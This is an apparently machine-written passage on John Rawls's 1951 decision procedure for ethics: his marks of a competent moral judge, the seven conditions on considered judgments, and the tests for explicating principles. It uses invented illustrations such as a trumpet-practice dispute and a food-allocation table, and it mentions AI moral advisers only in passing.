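# Rawls's Competent Moral Judges: The 1951 Procedure, Its Critics and Its Use for Certifying AI Judges

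## The problem Rawls set out to solve, up to 1950

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) published *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* in 1951, two decades before *A Theory of Justice* made him famous. The article proposed a way to justify moral principles without assuming any moral truths at the start. The procedure is to identify competent moral judges, keep the verdicts they give under good conditions, and look for principles that fit those verdicts. Rawls defined a competent judge as a person with enough intelligence, knowledge, reasonableness and sympathetic understanding of human interests for their moral verdicts to count as evidence, whatever those verdicts are. Philosophers have disputed the procedure's worth ever since, and the same difficulty now arises over artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people consult on moral matters.

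### Choosing a judge without an answer key

The difficulty is practical. Suppose a hospital must choose among several candidates to decide which of two patients gets its last intensive-care bed. If it were hiring a weather forecaster, it could compare each candidate's past forecasts with the weather that followed. Moral verdicts can't be checked against later events in this way. The staff can compare the candidates' past verdicts with their own moral beliefs, but if the staff are wrong about how much a patient's age should matter, this test will favour candidates who share the mistake. A hospital with the opposite beliefs would pick an opposite judge by the same method, and neither hospital could give the other any reason to accept the result. Philosophers call this begging the question, because the test assumes what is in dispute. Staff who could reliably mark the candidates' answers would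 also have little need to appoint a judge.

Certification here means giving grounds to trust a moral judge when there is no agreed list of correct answers to check the judge against. Cholbi may well be right about what moral expertise consists in, but his account is of little use to people who are looking for an expert because they cannot agree on a moral theory. On his account, an expert must hold the correct theory, so finding one would mean settling the theory first. If utilitarianism (roughly, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare) is correct, the expert must embrace it and invoke it in giving advice; if Kant's ethics is correct, the expert must be a Kantian.

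Rawls instead looked for characteristics that an observer could recognise without knowing how the person would decide the disputed case. He was worried about circularity, where an argument's conclusion is already among its premises. He wanted one ground for accepting a principle to be that competent judges seem to apply it intuitively, without consciously working from it. If a selector admitted as competent only those who divide things equally, the judges would all support the principle that people with equal claims should get equal shares, but their agreement would be no evidence for the principle because the admission rule produced it.

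Philosophers had tried to define correctness through qualified judges long before this. David Hume, in the essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), located the standard of beauty in the joint verdict of "true judges", critics of good sense and delicate feeling who have practised, compared many works and rid themselves of prejudice. He saw that such critics would have to be told apart from pretenders, but held that this, at least, was a question of fact. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), applied a similar test to pleasures, holding that the more desirable of two is the one that all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer. Mill's test is closer to being circular, because he suggested that people who have known the higher pleasures and give themselves over to the lower ones have already lost the capacity for the higher. This comes near to disqualifying judges for preferring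 the wrong pleasure.

### Moral argument under suspicion

When Rawls returned from the Second World War and began graduate work at Princeton, many English-speaking philosophers doubted that anyone could be good at making moral judgments. The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, held that a statement has factual content only if experience could bear on its truth. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer applied this view to ethics. He assigned the description of moral experience and its causes to psychology or sociology, and he classed exhortations to virtue as exclamations or commands, which belong to no branch of philosophy or science. He held that a verdict such as "stealing is wrong" expresses a feeling, which is neither true nor false, a position called emotivism. On this view, two people can correct each other about the facts of a theft, but if they agree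 on all the facts and still differ over whether it was wrong, they have nothing left to argue about, and neither can be the better judge.

Rawls responded to the positivist position in his doctoral dissertation, which *The Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* (Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila, 2013) describes in detail. He thought the position was popular because ethics had no suitable method and because readings of anthropological research at the time supported relativism, the view that no moral code is better founded than another. He also opposed authoritarians, since they too treat moral reasoning as futile. He answered both by appealing to democracy. If political authority comes mainly from laws that citizens arrive at through reasoned public discussion, then citizens need rational ways of supporting ethical principles, and an account of those ways belongs to democratic theory as much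 as to philosophy.

Baranowski's *How to Do Things with Justice* describes how Rawls also dreaded the moral scepticism that he saw spreading through the 1920s and 1930s. Elites had come to doubt that moral values were open to rational discussion, and the century's great atrocities had escalated. But the need for moral reasoning does not show that such reasoning is possible, and an emotivist could share Rawls's dread without revising emotivism. Rawls knew this and kept the argument from democracy separate from the claim that rational moral argument is possible. He devoted most of the dissertation to that claim.

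Rawls's main step in the *Outline* was to make the objectivity of morals depend on whether there is a reasonable method for validating and invalidating moral rules, strong enough to settle at least some cases. He took this standard from science, where knowledge is objective, he wrote, because there is a reasonable and reliable method for showing its propositions to be true. He set aside the questions on which people commonly thought objectivity depended, which were whether values exist as ideal entities, whether emotions cause moral judgments, and how much moral codes vary around the world. An emotivist could therefore be right about where moral judgments come from without proving anything about whether they can be tested.

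This weakens the positivist case considerably. But a determined positivist could grant that a method exists and that sensible people would all accept its results, and still deny that the results are true in the way a finding of chemistry is. Rawls would have to reply that objectivity never meant anything more than this, in chemistry or anywhere else. Whether that is so depends on how well he could show the likeness between ethics and science.

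### The model of inductive logic

Rawls had in mind science's rules of evidence. By "inductive logic" he meant the principles for deciding how far evidence supports a conclusion that it does not prove. A doctor who hears that ten patients took a remedy and recovered will think the evidence weak if patients with the same illness usually recover without it. That reaction follows a principle, something like "compare the treated with the untreated", but people reacted this way long before anyone wrote the principle down.

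Such principles cannot get their authority from deductive logic, because they don't follow from its laws, and it would be circular to defend them with evidence that counts as good only if they are accepted. As Rawls describes the practice, students of inductive logic start from the intuitive judgments of credibility that people make in daily life and in science when they have a theory and its evidence before them. They try to state principles that account for the full variety of these judgments. They then check whether the principles win the assent of competent investigators, help people who are perplexed about how to weigh some piece of evidence, and hold up against well-settled habits of appraising evidence that don't fit with the rest. In the medical example, the principle of comparison would pass this last check if doctors, on reflection, gave up their confidence in an old remedy that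 had never been tested by comparison.

On this model, ethical principles would help someone decide whether to carry out a proposed line of conduct, given the situation and the interests the conduct affects, much as inductive logic helps an inquirer decide how far to believe a theory given its evidence. In both cases, inquirers derive the principles from trusted judgments and test them against those judgments. Rawls's later and better-known idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments to each other until they fit, has often been traced to Nelson Goodman's remarks on induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila dispute this origin, partly because Rawls was already drawing on inductive logic in his dissertation, years before Goodman's book came out.

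The analogy gives Rawls a pattern to copy and shifts the burden of proof. Hardly anyone stops trusting evidence because the principles for weighing it lack an independent foundation, so a critic has to explain why ethics should meet a stricter standard. But people trust scientific ways of weighing evidence at least partly because they have led to correct predictions and working machines, and ethics has no comparable record. Rawls acknowledged that he had to assume people have a capacity for knowing right and wrong, as they have for knowing true and false. He could support this assumption only by the method's eventual success. If someone used the method to produce satisfactory principles, which had not yet happened in 1950, their existence would be evidence of the capacity, much as the growth of science is evidence of a capacity for knowing true and false.

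### The dissertation of 1950

Rawls's dissertation, "A Study in the Grounds of Ethical Knowledge", concentrates on judgments about how good or bad a person's character is. He had finished it by about the autumn of 1948, according to the blog post *Philosophy of science as it was taught to John Rawls* (2012), which reprints several pages of it. He did not defend it at Princeton until February 1950 because his funding required him to remain a student. He had spent a year at Cornell, where he came to know the philosophers Norman Malcolm and Max Black, and Black is the most likely source of his philosophy of science.

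Rawls had thus learned a good deal from the positivists he opposed. Gališanka, in the intellectual biography *John Rawls*, goes further and argues that Rawls's whole conception of moral philosophy originated in logical positivism, which had supposedly ended such work. Rawls took over its picture of science, treated ethical judgments as data, and tried to find the laws that govern them. The only large change he needed was to use the "rational judgments" of "reasonable men" as data instead of a physicist's observations. In 1951 he replaced these terms with "considered judgments" and "competent judges".

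The work has three steps. The theorist first collects the rational judgments that reasonable men have made about particular cases. The theorist then formulates general principles that capture what stays the same in these judgments across many judges and very different cases, as a single law of motion holds for a falling stone and a thrown ball. Rawls called this step "explication". Finally, the theorist checks that the principles yield both the collected judgments and new ones.

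He also laid down a rule about the data, which he called "methodological physicalism". The name echoes a doctrine of the Vienna positivists about the language of science, but Rawls's rule concerned method. Wherever possible, theorists must test their theories against "objective data which can be checked by the community of investigators". A theorist may not defend a principle by reporting what a moral word feels as if it means, since nobody else can check the report. The evidence must be judgments that people have actually made. The rule also covers the judges, so other investigators must be able to establish that someone is intelligent, well informed and open-minded without first asking whether that person's verdicts are good. Rawls's answer to the hospital case is that its staff could disagree about every moral question and still agree on which candidates had these characteristics.

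The investigators can check that a person of a certain kind gave a certain verdict, but they cannot check in the same way that the verdict was right. A pollster could report accurately that nine people in ten condemn a practice even if all nine were mistaken. Describing moral opinion is therefore different from justifying a principle, since to justify a principle is to give someone a reason to accept it and act on it. For Ayer, a collection of moral judgments, however careful, is material for psychology or sociology, and Rawls seemed to be offering just such a collection.

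Rawls's answer had two parts. The *Outline* points out that a psychologist looks for the causes of moral judgments and studies everyone's, whereas an explication ignores causes and uses only the judgments of a selected class of people. This distinguishes the two inquiries but does not yet justify anything, because the explication still only reports what some people think. The dissertation makes a more interesting argument, that a theory can lead people to revise the judgments it was based on. In the preliminary stage of inquiry, the theory must fit the judgments of reasonable men, but those judgments can change later. Someone who sees that a few of their judgments conflict with a principle that accounts for most of the others may decide to give up the few.

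Rawls's example is a social reformer who shows people that an accepted judgment or custom conflicts with a principle underlying most of their soundest opinions, and urges them to revise it to fit the principle. Physics has no equivalent, because planets don't change how they move in response to Newton's theory.

Rawls raised an objection to this contrast himself. Physicists also reject some data because of their theories. If an observer reports that a heavy body floated upward, they will sooner doubt the observer than the theory. He cited Black's review of the philosopher Karl Popper, which argued that scientists ignore a strictly unique experiment, however discordant, unless they believe that others could repeat it. Rawls replied that the resemblance is superficial. The physicist weighs probabilities and concludes that the reported event most likely never happened. Nobody doubts that people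 make discordant moral judgments every day, and the moral theorist asks them to revise those judgments.

A mere record of opinion could not support that request, so the argument does move the method some way from description towards justification. It also weakens the data, because judgments that principles may overrule are not quite the fixed evidence that the comparison with observation suggested. Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila think the tension is mild, since they read the judgments as a firm base and revision as a minor element. Rawls did say that an explication could hardly lead people to change all their judgments. But he also counted the power to reform common morality as part of the value of an ethical theory, which suggests that revision was more than a minor element.

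Part of Rawls's case for deferring to these judgments was that reasonable men make them in circumstances that limit personal bias, and that several people reach the same ones independently. He thought this a better basis than the traditional appeals to moral intuition, the authority of reason, divine revelation or the meanings of words. But the method requires all reasonable persons to already share enough judgments to yield a set of principles, which Gališanka calls a contestable commitment. A relativist would cite the anthropologists' reports to argue that they do not.

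Rawls's other line of defence was that the method works, but his dissertation supports this less than he supposed. One of the principles he offered is that a person who merely contemplates an evil action has a less bad character than one who contemplates it and does it. Most readers will agree, but as Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila observe, Rawls started with the principle and then supported it with general maxims of practical reason (such as that it is reasonable to adopt appropriate means to appropriate ends), common-sense beliefs and passages from the New Testament. He did not reach it by collecting verdicts on particular people and looking for what they had in common. They conclude that his main argument for the method collapses. That is perhaps too strong, since somebody else may still be able to carry out the procedure.

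## How the 1951 procedure chose judges and judgments

Early in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls lists four marks of a competent moral judge, and then seven conditions that a competent judge's verdict must meet before it counts as evidence. He needed both lists because competent judges sometimes judge badly. For example, a fair-minded and well-informed person may still give a worthless verdict on a boundary dispute over their own garden.

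Rawls called a verdict that meets all seven conditions a considered judgment. The phrase is better known from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it more loosely, and it is easy to read the later book into the 1951 article. Mikhail (2011) warns in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* against treating Rawls's method as a single notion. He writes that the 1951 account differs from the later one in much more than lacking the name "reflective equilibrium".

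### The four marks of a competent judge

A competent judge needs intelligence, by which Rawls meant the ability that intelligence tests are designed to measure. He thought success in any type of inquiry requires it. For example, someone who can't follow the order of events in a quarrel over a lease can't judge it well, however kind they are. But Rawls required only normal intelligence. He assumed, without arguing for it, that people of ordinary intelligence have moral insight just as brilliant people do.

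The judge must also know what one can reasonably expect an average intelligent person to know about the world and the usual consequences of common actions. In addition, the judge must know the particular facts of each case on which someone asks for an opinion. Because these facts differ from case to case, the same person could be competent to judge a quarrel in their own street but not one in a distant hospital. Rawls includes the knowledge requirement because, he argues, the more people know, the more likely they are to succeed in further inquiry.

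Rawls did not require expert training. He says a competent judge needs no special training in logic or mathematics, and he does not list acquaintance with moral philosophy among the marks of competence. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, considers what would follow if such acquaintance were required. A judge who had to know all or nearly all philosophies would need to be a sage. A panel of specialists could divide the work, but it would have to be impracticably large, and its members would no longer be the ordinary people Rawls wanted.

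Rawls describes reasonableness more fully than the other marks and gives four tests for it. Suppose a manager asks a colleague whether to dismiss an employee who is often late. A reasonable colleague is willing to use the rules of inductive logic in deciding what to believe, and so will not conclude from one rumour that the employee is lazy. Faced with a moral question, the colleague looks for reasons for and against each possible course, which here might include a warning or different hours as well as dismissal. The colleague also keeps an open mind, and even after leaning towards dismissal will reconsider on learning that the employee looks after a sick parent in the mornings.

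The remaining test concerns self-knowledge. Reasonable people know, or try to know, their own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings, and make a conscientious effort to allow for them. If the colleague has always been punctual and finds lateness irritating, they should allow for that irritation. Rawls describes two ways of failing this test. Some people overlook how prejudice influences even their most sincere efforts to be fair. Others give in to their prejudices because they think these will decide the matter sooner or later anyway.

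All four tests concern how a person forms opinions. The test of open-mindedness, for example, requires a person to be willing to reconsider an opinion, but not to change it. Rawls classed these habits as intellectual virtues and included them because a good investigator in any field needs them as well as ability and information.

Rawls's last mark of a competent judge is sympathetic knowledge of the human interests that conflict in moral cases. He later defines an interest as any need, want or liking for some good that a person has put forward as an express claim. He imagines these claims coming before a body of competent judges who sit as an ethical court, not a legal one. The judges have to understand what each claim means to the person who makes it, which is different from knowing the facts of the case. One can know how many hours a week a neighbour spends at a mosque or a football ground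 without understanding why it matters to them.

Rawls also gives tests for sympathetic knowledge. A judge shows it partly by having experienced firsthand the goods that the interests represent, and the more interests a judge has experienced, the better. Since nobody has experienced them all, a judge must also be able to appraise unfamiliar interests by imagination. Judges may not assume that their own preferences measure an interest's real worth, and they must be both able and anxious to find out what it means to the people who share it.

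In the final and most demanding test, the judge must imagine all the conflicting interests and the relevant facts, and appraise each interest as carefully as if it were their own. They then ask what they would think just if every one of these interests were as thoroughly theirs as it is the other people's, and decide as their sense of justice requires. Rawls gives no rule for combining the interests. If he had told judges to add them up and favour the greater total, he would have written utilitarianism into the definition of competence.

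Rawls called these habits of sympathy the "virtues of moral insight", and he justified them more guardedly than the other marks. He says that intelligence, knowledge and reasonableness are found to help with every type of inquiry, whereas people *believe* the habits of sympathy are necessary for fair decisions on moral issues. He adds that the habits secure the conditions in which moral insight, if it exists, is most likely to operate, but do not define its nature or content.

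People have each of these characteristics to different degrees, and Rawls did not say exactly how much of each a judge needs. He admitted that the tests are vague and that any group would probably include someone whom observers could not classify, so he used only the people who pass beyond any reasonable doubt. He thought the tests still pick out a recognisable type because people notice this pattern of characteristics in everyday life. They call those who have it to an unusual degree "reasonable" or "impartial", and when their own interests are at stake, they want people of that character to decide the case.

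These judges are real people with limitations, and Rawls relies on many of them rather than one, as Alican points out. Other philosophers have defined right action by the reactions of a single "ideal observer", an imaginary spectator who knows everything relevant and favours nobody. An investigator can find people who have the four marks and record what they decide, but cannot consult an imaginary spectator.

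### Competence without verdicts

None of the marks of a competent judge refers to the judge's moral opinions. In the *Outline*, Rawls forbids a selector to define competent judges by what they say in particular cases or by the principles they express or adopt. Such a definition would make the procedure circular, as with the selector who admits only people who divide things equally.

A selector could use such a definition to support any principle. One selector might count people as competent only if they give scarce goods to whoever needs them most, and a rival only if they give them to whoever has contributed most. Both principles would then have perfect support, even though they give opposite answers. The same problem arises if the selector requires particular verdicts instead of a principle. A long enough list of verdicts in favour of the needy will admit only judges whose decisions fit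 the principle of need, so the selector will later find in those decisions a principle that the list had already built in.

Rawls wrote that we cannot define a judge by the acceptance of certain principles "at least at the beginning of our inquiry". This qualification suggests that once some principles have passed every test, understanding them might count towards a person's competence. Rawls did not develop the idea, and the definition he uses does not mention principles.

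Alican illustrates the rule with Athens in the time of Pericles, in the fifth century BC, where people held that justice allowed and even required distinctions of class. Alican argues that the selector cannot dismiss these Athenians as incompetent judges merely because their view of justice is repugnant to us. The selector may still exclude a particular Athenian who lacks one of the marks, for instance someone who never tried to imagine what slavery was like for a slave, but the evidence must come from how that person went about judging.

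Alican applies the same point to families who sell their daughters into marriage. He claims that Rawls's procedure cannot reject the practice in advance. The selector has to take the case to the judges and may not choose them by how they would decide it. Alican does not claim that the practice is just, or that a good procedure ought to approve it.

A definition can avoid this circularity and still be a bad one. Suppose a political movement declares that only members of a certain race, or only industrial workers, can tell what justice requires. An observer could check a person's ancestry or occupation without asking for any moral opinions, so this definition, like Rawls's, does not mention verdicts. Rawls instead objected that ideologies claim a monopoly of the knowledge of truth and justice for some race, social class or institutional group, and define competence by characteristics that have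 no known connection with coming to know anything.

Rawls chose his four marks because experience shows that without them we can't reasonably expect that a person may come to know something. He also noted that people everywhere can have them, and often do to some degree, so they don't belong to any one race or class. A person with all four may still decide a case wrongly. Rawls holds only that we would have no good reason to expect a person without the marks to decide correctly.

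A defender of the workers' movement might answer that poverty teaches people things about justice that the comfortable never learn. Rawls's account can accept much of this, because a judge who has been poor has direct experience of some of the interests in conflict, and that is the first thing Rawls looks for under sympathetic knowledge. But the experience would count in favour of anyone who had had it, whatever their class now, and others could partly make up for lacking it by using their imagination, so workers would not be the only competent judges.

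### The seven conditions on a verdict

After finding competent judges, the investigator selects which of their judgments to use. Rawls reasoned that if competent judges are the people most likely to decide correctly, the investigator should pick out the judgments most likely to be correct, given the circumstances in which the judges made them.

The judge must be immune from all the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the verdict. Rawls's example is that nobody will punish the judge for deciding one way rather than the other. An employee judging between a colleague and the manager who sets the employee's pay does not meet this condition. The judge must also, so far as possible, have nothing to gain from the verdict in any immediate and personal way. Rawls justifies both requirements on the ground that fear and partiality are recognised obstacles to justice. The requirements exclude verdicts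 in which judges have to weigh the merit of one of their own interests, although a competent judge must imagine every interest in the case as their own.

Rawls required each case to involve an actual conflict of interests, so he excluded all judgments on hypothetical cases. He preferred cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to come up in ordinary life, because he wanted people to judge familiar problems that they have had a chance to reflect on. These criteria would rule out much of what moral philosophers now discuss, including the invented cases in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

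It also affects where the investigator should look for evidence. Rawls wanted the judgments that competent people make from day to day as moral issues arise, and he thought that common-sense morality and various aspects of legal procedure already embody many of them. An investigator could therefore begin with decisions people have already made, without having to assemble and question a panel.

Before giving the verdict, the judge must have inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair opportunity to state their side. This condition removes ignorance as a source of error. Rawls says a person who doesn't know the relevant facts can reach a just decision only by chance. A verdict that is right by chance is no guide to the next case. The condition overlaps with the requirement that a competent judge be knowledgeable, but it also requires a fair hearing. A judge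 who already knew all the facts but refused to hear one of the parties would fail it. A hearing also helps the judge sympathize with the parties, who can usually explain better than anyone else what their interests mean to them.

The judge must feel sure of the verdict. Rawls called this feeling "certitude" and distinguished it from certainty, which is a logical relation between a proposition and the evidence for it. A person can feel sure of something on poor evidence, or doubt something that the evidence strongly supports, so certitude does not show that a verdict is right. Rawls required it because it seems more useful to study judgments that people feel to be correct than judgments that seem wrong or confused even to the people who make them. A judge can meet this requirement and still listen to objections with an open mind.

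An investigator could check the conditions described so far by looking at one judge and the circumstances of one verdict, but stability requires evidence about other judges. Competent judges at other times and places must have given the same verdict on similar cases, and Rawls counts cases as similar when the relevant facts and the competing interests are similar. He gives two examples of unstable judgments. In one, competent judges decide a type of case one way one day and another way the next. In the other, a third of them decide one way, a third decide the opposite way, and the rest say that they don't know. None of the verdicts in either example is a considered judgment. Rawls writes that it seems unreasonable to have any confidence that a judgment is correct if competent people disagree about it.

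The stability condition removes peculiarities of one person, period or place that the other conditions miss. Alican calls verdicts that meet all the other conditions "sensible" moral judgments, so a considered judgment is a sensible judgment on which all or nearly all competent judges agree. Critics therefore cannot object that considered judgments vary from judge to judge, because verdicts that vary in this way do not count as considered judgments. They have to ask how many sensible judgments would meet the stability condition.

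Here the investigator compares the judges' verdicts with one another, never with a preferred answer, and the comparison removes judgments but leaves the judges in place. This is consistent with the rule against selecting by verdict. A judge who dissents from all the other competent judges on a case remains competent, and a dissent that enough judges share helps show that the question is unsettled.

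Finally, the verdict must be intuitive with respect to ethical principles. Rawls meant that the judge must not reach it by consciously and systematically using ethical principles, so far as introspection can show. An intuitive judgment need not be impulsive or instinctive. It may follow a thorough inquiry into the facts and long reflection on the consequences of different decisions. The judge may even apply a common-sense rule, such as that people ought to keep their promises.

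The reason is again circularity. Rawls says we cannot honestly test a principle with judgments that people reached by applying it. His next step is explication, in which a close fit between principles and considered judgments counts as one ground for accepting the principles. If a convinced utilitarian decides by calculating which option produces the most welfare, the verdict will fit utilitarianism, but only because the judge used utilitarianism to reach it.

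The requirement that judgments be intuitive therefore has a different purpose from the other conditions, which exclude verdicts likely to be mistaken through fear, partiality, unfamiliarity, ignorance, confusion or idiosyncrasy. A verdict derived from a principle may be correct, and Rawls excludes it only to keep the later test from being circular. He says that "certain requirements" prevent circularity, but he gives that reason only for this one.

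A judgment that meets all these conditions states only that, given the facts of the case and the interests in conflict, one interest takes preference over the others. The judge will have weighed reasons for and against each course, as a reasonable person does, but the judgment includes no reasons. Rawls wanted a record of the preference the judge felt in view of the facts, and the principles were to supply general grounds for it.

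### A quarrel about trumpet practice

An ordinary dispute can show how the filter would work. A nurse who works nights sleeps until three in the afternoon. The student in the flat above practises the trumpet from one until three and has an audition in two months. The basement laundry room is empty in the afternoons, and the nurse would not hear a trumpet played there. They ask a retired postman on the ground floor to settle the matter.

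The postman is of ordinary intelligence and knows what weeks of broken sleep do to people. His neighbours know him as someone who hears people out. He admits that he has little patience with brass instruments and tries to allow for it. He knows the nurse's interest first-hand from years of early shifts. He has never played an instrument, so he asks the student what the audition means to her and tries to imagine having worked towards it for ten years. He visits both flats and listens to the trumpet from the nurse's bedroom. His own flat is too far away for him to hear it, and neither neighbour can reward or punish him.

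He decides that the nurse's interest in sleeping takes preference over the student's interest in practising at home during those two hours. He feels sure of this and did not derive it from a theory. Suppose also that people like him, in other buildings and other years, have decided similar disputes the same way. His verdict then meets all seven conditions. A reader who would have sided with the student has no ground for rejecting it, because the conditions do not require the reader to agree.

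Now suppose the building's caretaker, who also has the four marks, hears the same evidence and agrees with the postman that the student should pay a weekly fee to use the laundry room. The caretaker may have been perfectly fair, but he stands to gain immediately and personally, so the investigator discards his verdict.

A philosophy lecturer on the second floor also sides with the nurse. She estimates how much welfare each arrangement would produce, finds that the nurse would lose more than the student, and applies the principle that one should maximize welfare. She has nothing to gain and has made no identifiable mistake. Her verdict fails because it isn't intuitive. It would fit the utilitarian principle however other competent people judged the case, so it cannot help to test that principle.

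The last failure needs a harder case, in which there is no laundry room, the audition is next week, and the student has nowhere else to practise. The postman inquires as carefully as before and again decides for the nurse, with the same certitude. But this time the investigator finds that competent people elsewhere have split over such cases, some favouring the sleeper, some favouring the musician, and others unable to decide. The postman's verdict is therefore not a considered judgment, although it is sensible in Alican's sense, and the same is true of the verdicts for the student. The postman has done nothing wrong, and he would judge the next dispute as well as he judged the first.

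All three discarded verdicts favour the nurse, as does the one that passed.

### What the selection takes for granted

The procedure works only if observers can recognise the marks of a competent judge. Rawls relied on everyday experience here, as he did when he admitted that his tests are vague. He assumed that people can tell, at least in the clear cases, who is well informed, open-minded and sympathetic before they know how that person will decide. People who disagree about the nurse and the student must be able to agree that the postman is the right sort of person to ask. Observers must also be able to recognise whether the conditions are met. For this they depend partly on the judge's own report, since nobody else can say directly whether the judge felt certain or had a principle in mind.

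The marks of a competent judge must also help a person come to know what is right. Rawls argued that they help people know things in general, and he took moral questions to be no exception. He acknowledged that this assumes there is something for moral insight to discover. In the *Outline*, he imagined someone demanding a reason to prefer these judges, and replied that people could hardly be expected to prefer judgments made under emotional duress, or judgments that unintelligent or mentally ill people made in ignorance of the facts. He added that a defender of inductive logic, if pressed far enough, would have to rely on the same kind of considerations.

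The procedure also depends on competent people largely agreeing. If they agreed on very little, the stability condition would leave the investigator with almost nothing from which to draw principles. Alican calls this agreement an axiomatic part of the procedure, because Rawls proceeds as if suitably qualified people, reflecting in the right way, would never arrive at judgments that competing principles explain. Rawls knew that moral codes and customs vary by time and place, but he did not regard this as decisive. A code reflects what a whole society accepts, while his procedure uses only the considered judgments of competent judges, which might have something in common even where the codes differ. He thought that finding out whether they do would require someone to produce the principles and test them, because neither analysis nor talk about possibilities could settle the question.

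## How the 1951 procedure tested principles

Considered judgments come without reasons, so even a large collection of them is little help to someone facing a case outside it. Rawls therefore looked for general principles that fit the collected judgments, and then asked what besides this fit could give people a reason to accept them.

### What an explication is

In the *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls calls such a set of principles an explication. A group of competent judges first gives considered judgments on a number of everyday cases, deciding intuitively rather than by applying principles. The principles are an explication of those judgments if any other competent person who applied the principles to the same cases, deliberately, intelligently and consistently, would reach the same verdict on each one.

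An explication's range is the set of considered judgments it has to cover, which might be all of them or only those about, say, sharing food. Rawls allowed only one way to show that an explication is unsatisfactory, which is to find considered judgments in its range that it fails to match. It can fail by giving no answer to a case or a different answer from the judges. A critic who only finds the principles cold or unfamiliar has not shown that anything is wrong with the explication.

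Rawls specified that an explication does not analyse the meaning of words such as "just" or report what people intend to assert when they use them. Many English-speaking moral philosophers of the time were working on those two questions, but even a perfect definition of "unjust" would not settle who should get the last parcel of food.

An explication is also not a theory of what causes moral judgments, whether that is the perception of a special moral property or attitudes that come from upbringing. Causes matter only in that consciously adopting the principles could cause someone to give the same verdicts.

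Rawls required the principles to be general directives that can be put in ordinary language that an average competent person can grasp. A completely successful explication covers all considered judgments with as few principles as possible. Without this demand for simplicity the task would be trivial, because an investigator could match every verdict by writing a separate principle for each case ("when a nurse who works nights lives below a trumpeter, favour the nurse") and learn nothing. Rawls admitted that he could not state the demand precisely. Counting principles is a rough measure, since a writer can turn two principles into one by joining them with "and".

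Rawls did not know whether any set of principles would do all this. He thought people might need to believe that such a set exists in order to find it, because those who doubt it are unlikely to make the great effort required.

### Four tests of a reasonable principle

Rawls regarded the search for an explication as an empirical inquiry into what certain people decide. He presumed only that if reasonable moral principles exist, the principles of a successful explication will at least come close to them. He proposed four tests for justifying the principles.

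The first is the fit with considered judgments itself. Rawls argued that these judgments are more likely than any others to represent the mature convictions of competent people, worked out under the best conditions available. Principles that fit them are therefore a better guide than principles that one person makes up. When the judgments come from many people and concern many kinds of case, individual leanings will tend to cancel out. This is a good argument about leanings that differ from judge to judge, but it doesn't address a prejudice that all the judges share.

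The investigator must then show the principle to competent judges and see whether they come to accept it. They should be free to criticise and discuss it openly, and each should reflect on it and compare it with their own considered judgments. Rawls hoped that some principles would gradually bring opinions together without coercion. This step adds to the test of fit, because judges might reject a principle even after learning that it matches all their verdicts. If they always favoured the needier claimant, and that claimant happened to speak first in every case, "favour whoever speaks first" would fit perfectly, but no sensible judge would adopt it.

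A reasonable principle should also help with cases that people still dispute and with difficult new cases. Rawls's example is punishment, which had been troubling moralists for some time. A principle that settled the problem to the satisfaction of all or nearly all competent judges would pass this test in one instance. Rawls compared the test to asking whether a scientific theory can predict facts that nobody knew when it was put forward. The comparison is apt because the stability condition has already removed disputed cases from the data, so an investigator can't build the principle to fit them in advance.

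Rawls's last test builds on the dissertation's idea that principles can lead people to revise their judgments. A principle passes if competent judges compare it with considered judgments that conflict with it and come to feel that the principle is right and the judgments are wrong. Rawls noticed that competent people often blame others for traits of character even though they accept a rule against condemning anyone for characteristics that the person could not have changed by choosing differently. For instance, a manager may despise a clerk for being timid, even though the clerk has been that way since childhood and has tried for years to be bolder. Rawls says that when someone points out the conflict, people in this position often decide on reflection that their blame was mistaken, and they keep the rule.

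A principle can correct the data in this way because Rawls never took the data to be infallible. He thought the considered judgments of competent judges were the most likely to reflect people's worked-out sense of right and wrong, but might still contain deviations and confusions. He thought the best way to find these was to compare the judgments with principles that had passed the other tests and see which seemed wrong on reflection. He considered it desirable, but not essential, to find out what had misled the judges, such as a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias. An explication has to cover all considered judgments except those the judges abandon after such a comparison.

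The procedure seems to let the theorist save any principle by calling the contrary judgments mistakes. As safeguards, the judges, not the theorist, decide what to give up, and they give up only part of what they had believed. But because the theorist need not explain the error, a change of conviction is enough for the principle to pass, and people also change their convictions when they are tired of arguing or when the other side is more eloquent. The requirement that discussion be free helps rule out changes caused by coercion, but it is less effective against eloquence.

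A principle is reasonable to the extent that it satisfies all the tests together. Rawls advised his readers to expect less than complete success and to look for explications of limited areas of morality before trying to explicate all of it.

### Twelve judges and ten disputes over food

An example with invented numbers shows how the counting might go. Suppose twelve towns run food stores during a hard winter, and each town has a competent judge who settles disputes. Ten kinds of dispute come up in every town, each between two people who claim a single parcel of food too small to divide. The judges decide intuitively, with nothing to gain or fear, and they do not change their minds during the winter. The investigator counts a verdict as stable if at least ten of the twelve judges gave it. Rawls set no figure and required only that the agreement hold "by and large".

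Two theorists propose rival sets of principles. The need set gives the parcel to the person who needs the food more or, if their needs are equal, to the one who has waited longer. The work set gives it to the person who did more work in the town's fields, with ties again going to the one who has waited longer. Each set has two principles, so neither is simpler. In the table, A and B are the claimants, and each case has a different pair.

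| Case | Greater need | More work | Longer wait | Judges' votes | Need set | Work set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | equal | A | A 12 | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B | A 11, B 1 | A | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | A 12 | A | A |
| 4 | equal | equal | A | A 10, B 2 | A | A |
| 5 | A | B | A | A 10, B 2 | A | B |
| 6 | A | equal | equal | A 12 | A | no answer |
| 7 | equal | A | A | A 11, B 1 | A | A |
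| 8 | A | B | B | A 2, B 10 | A | B |
| 9 | equal | A | B | A 7, B 5 | B | A |
| 10 | A | B | equal | A 4, B 4, undecided 4 | A | B |

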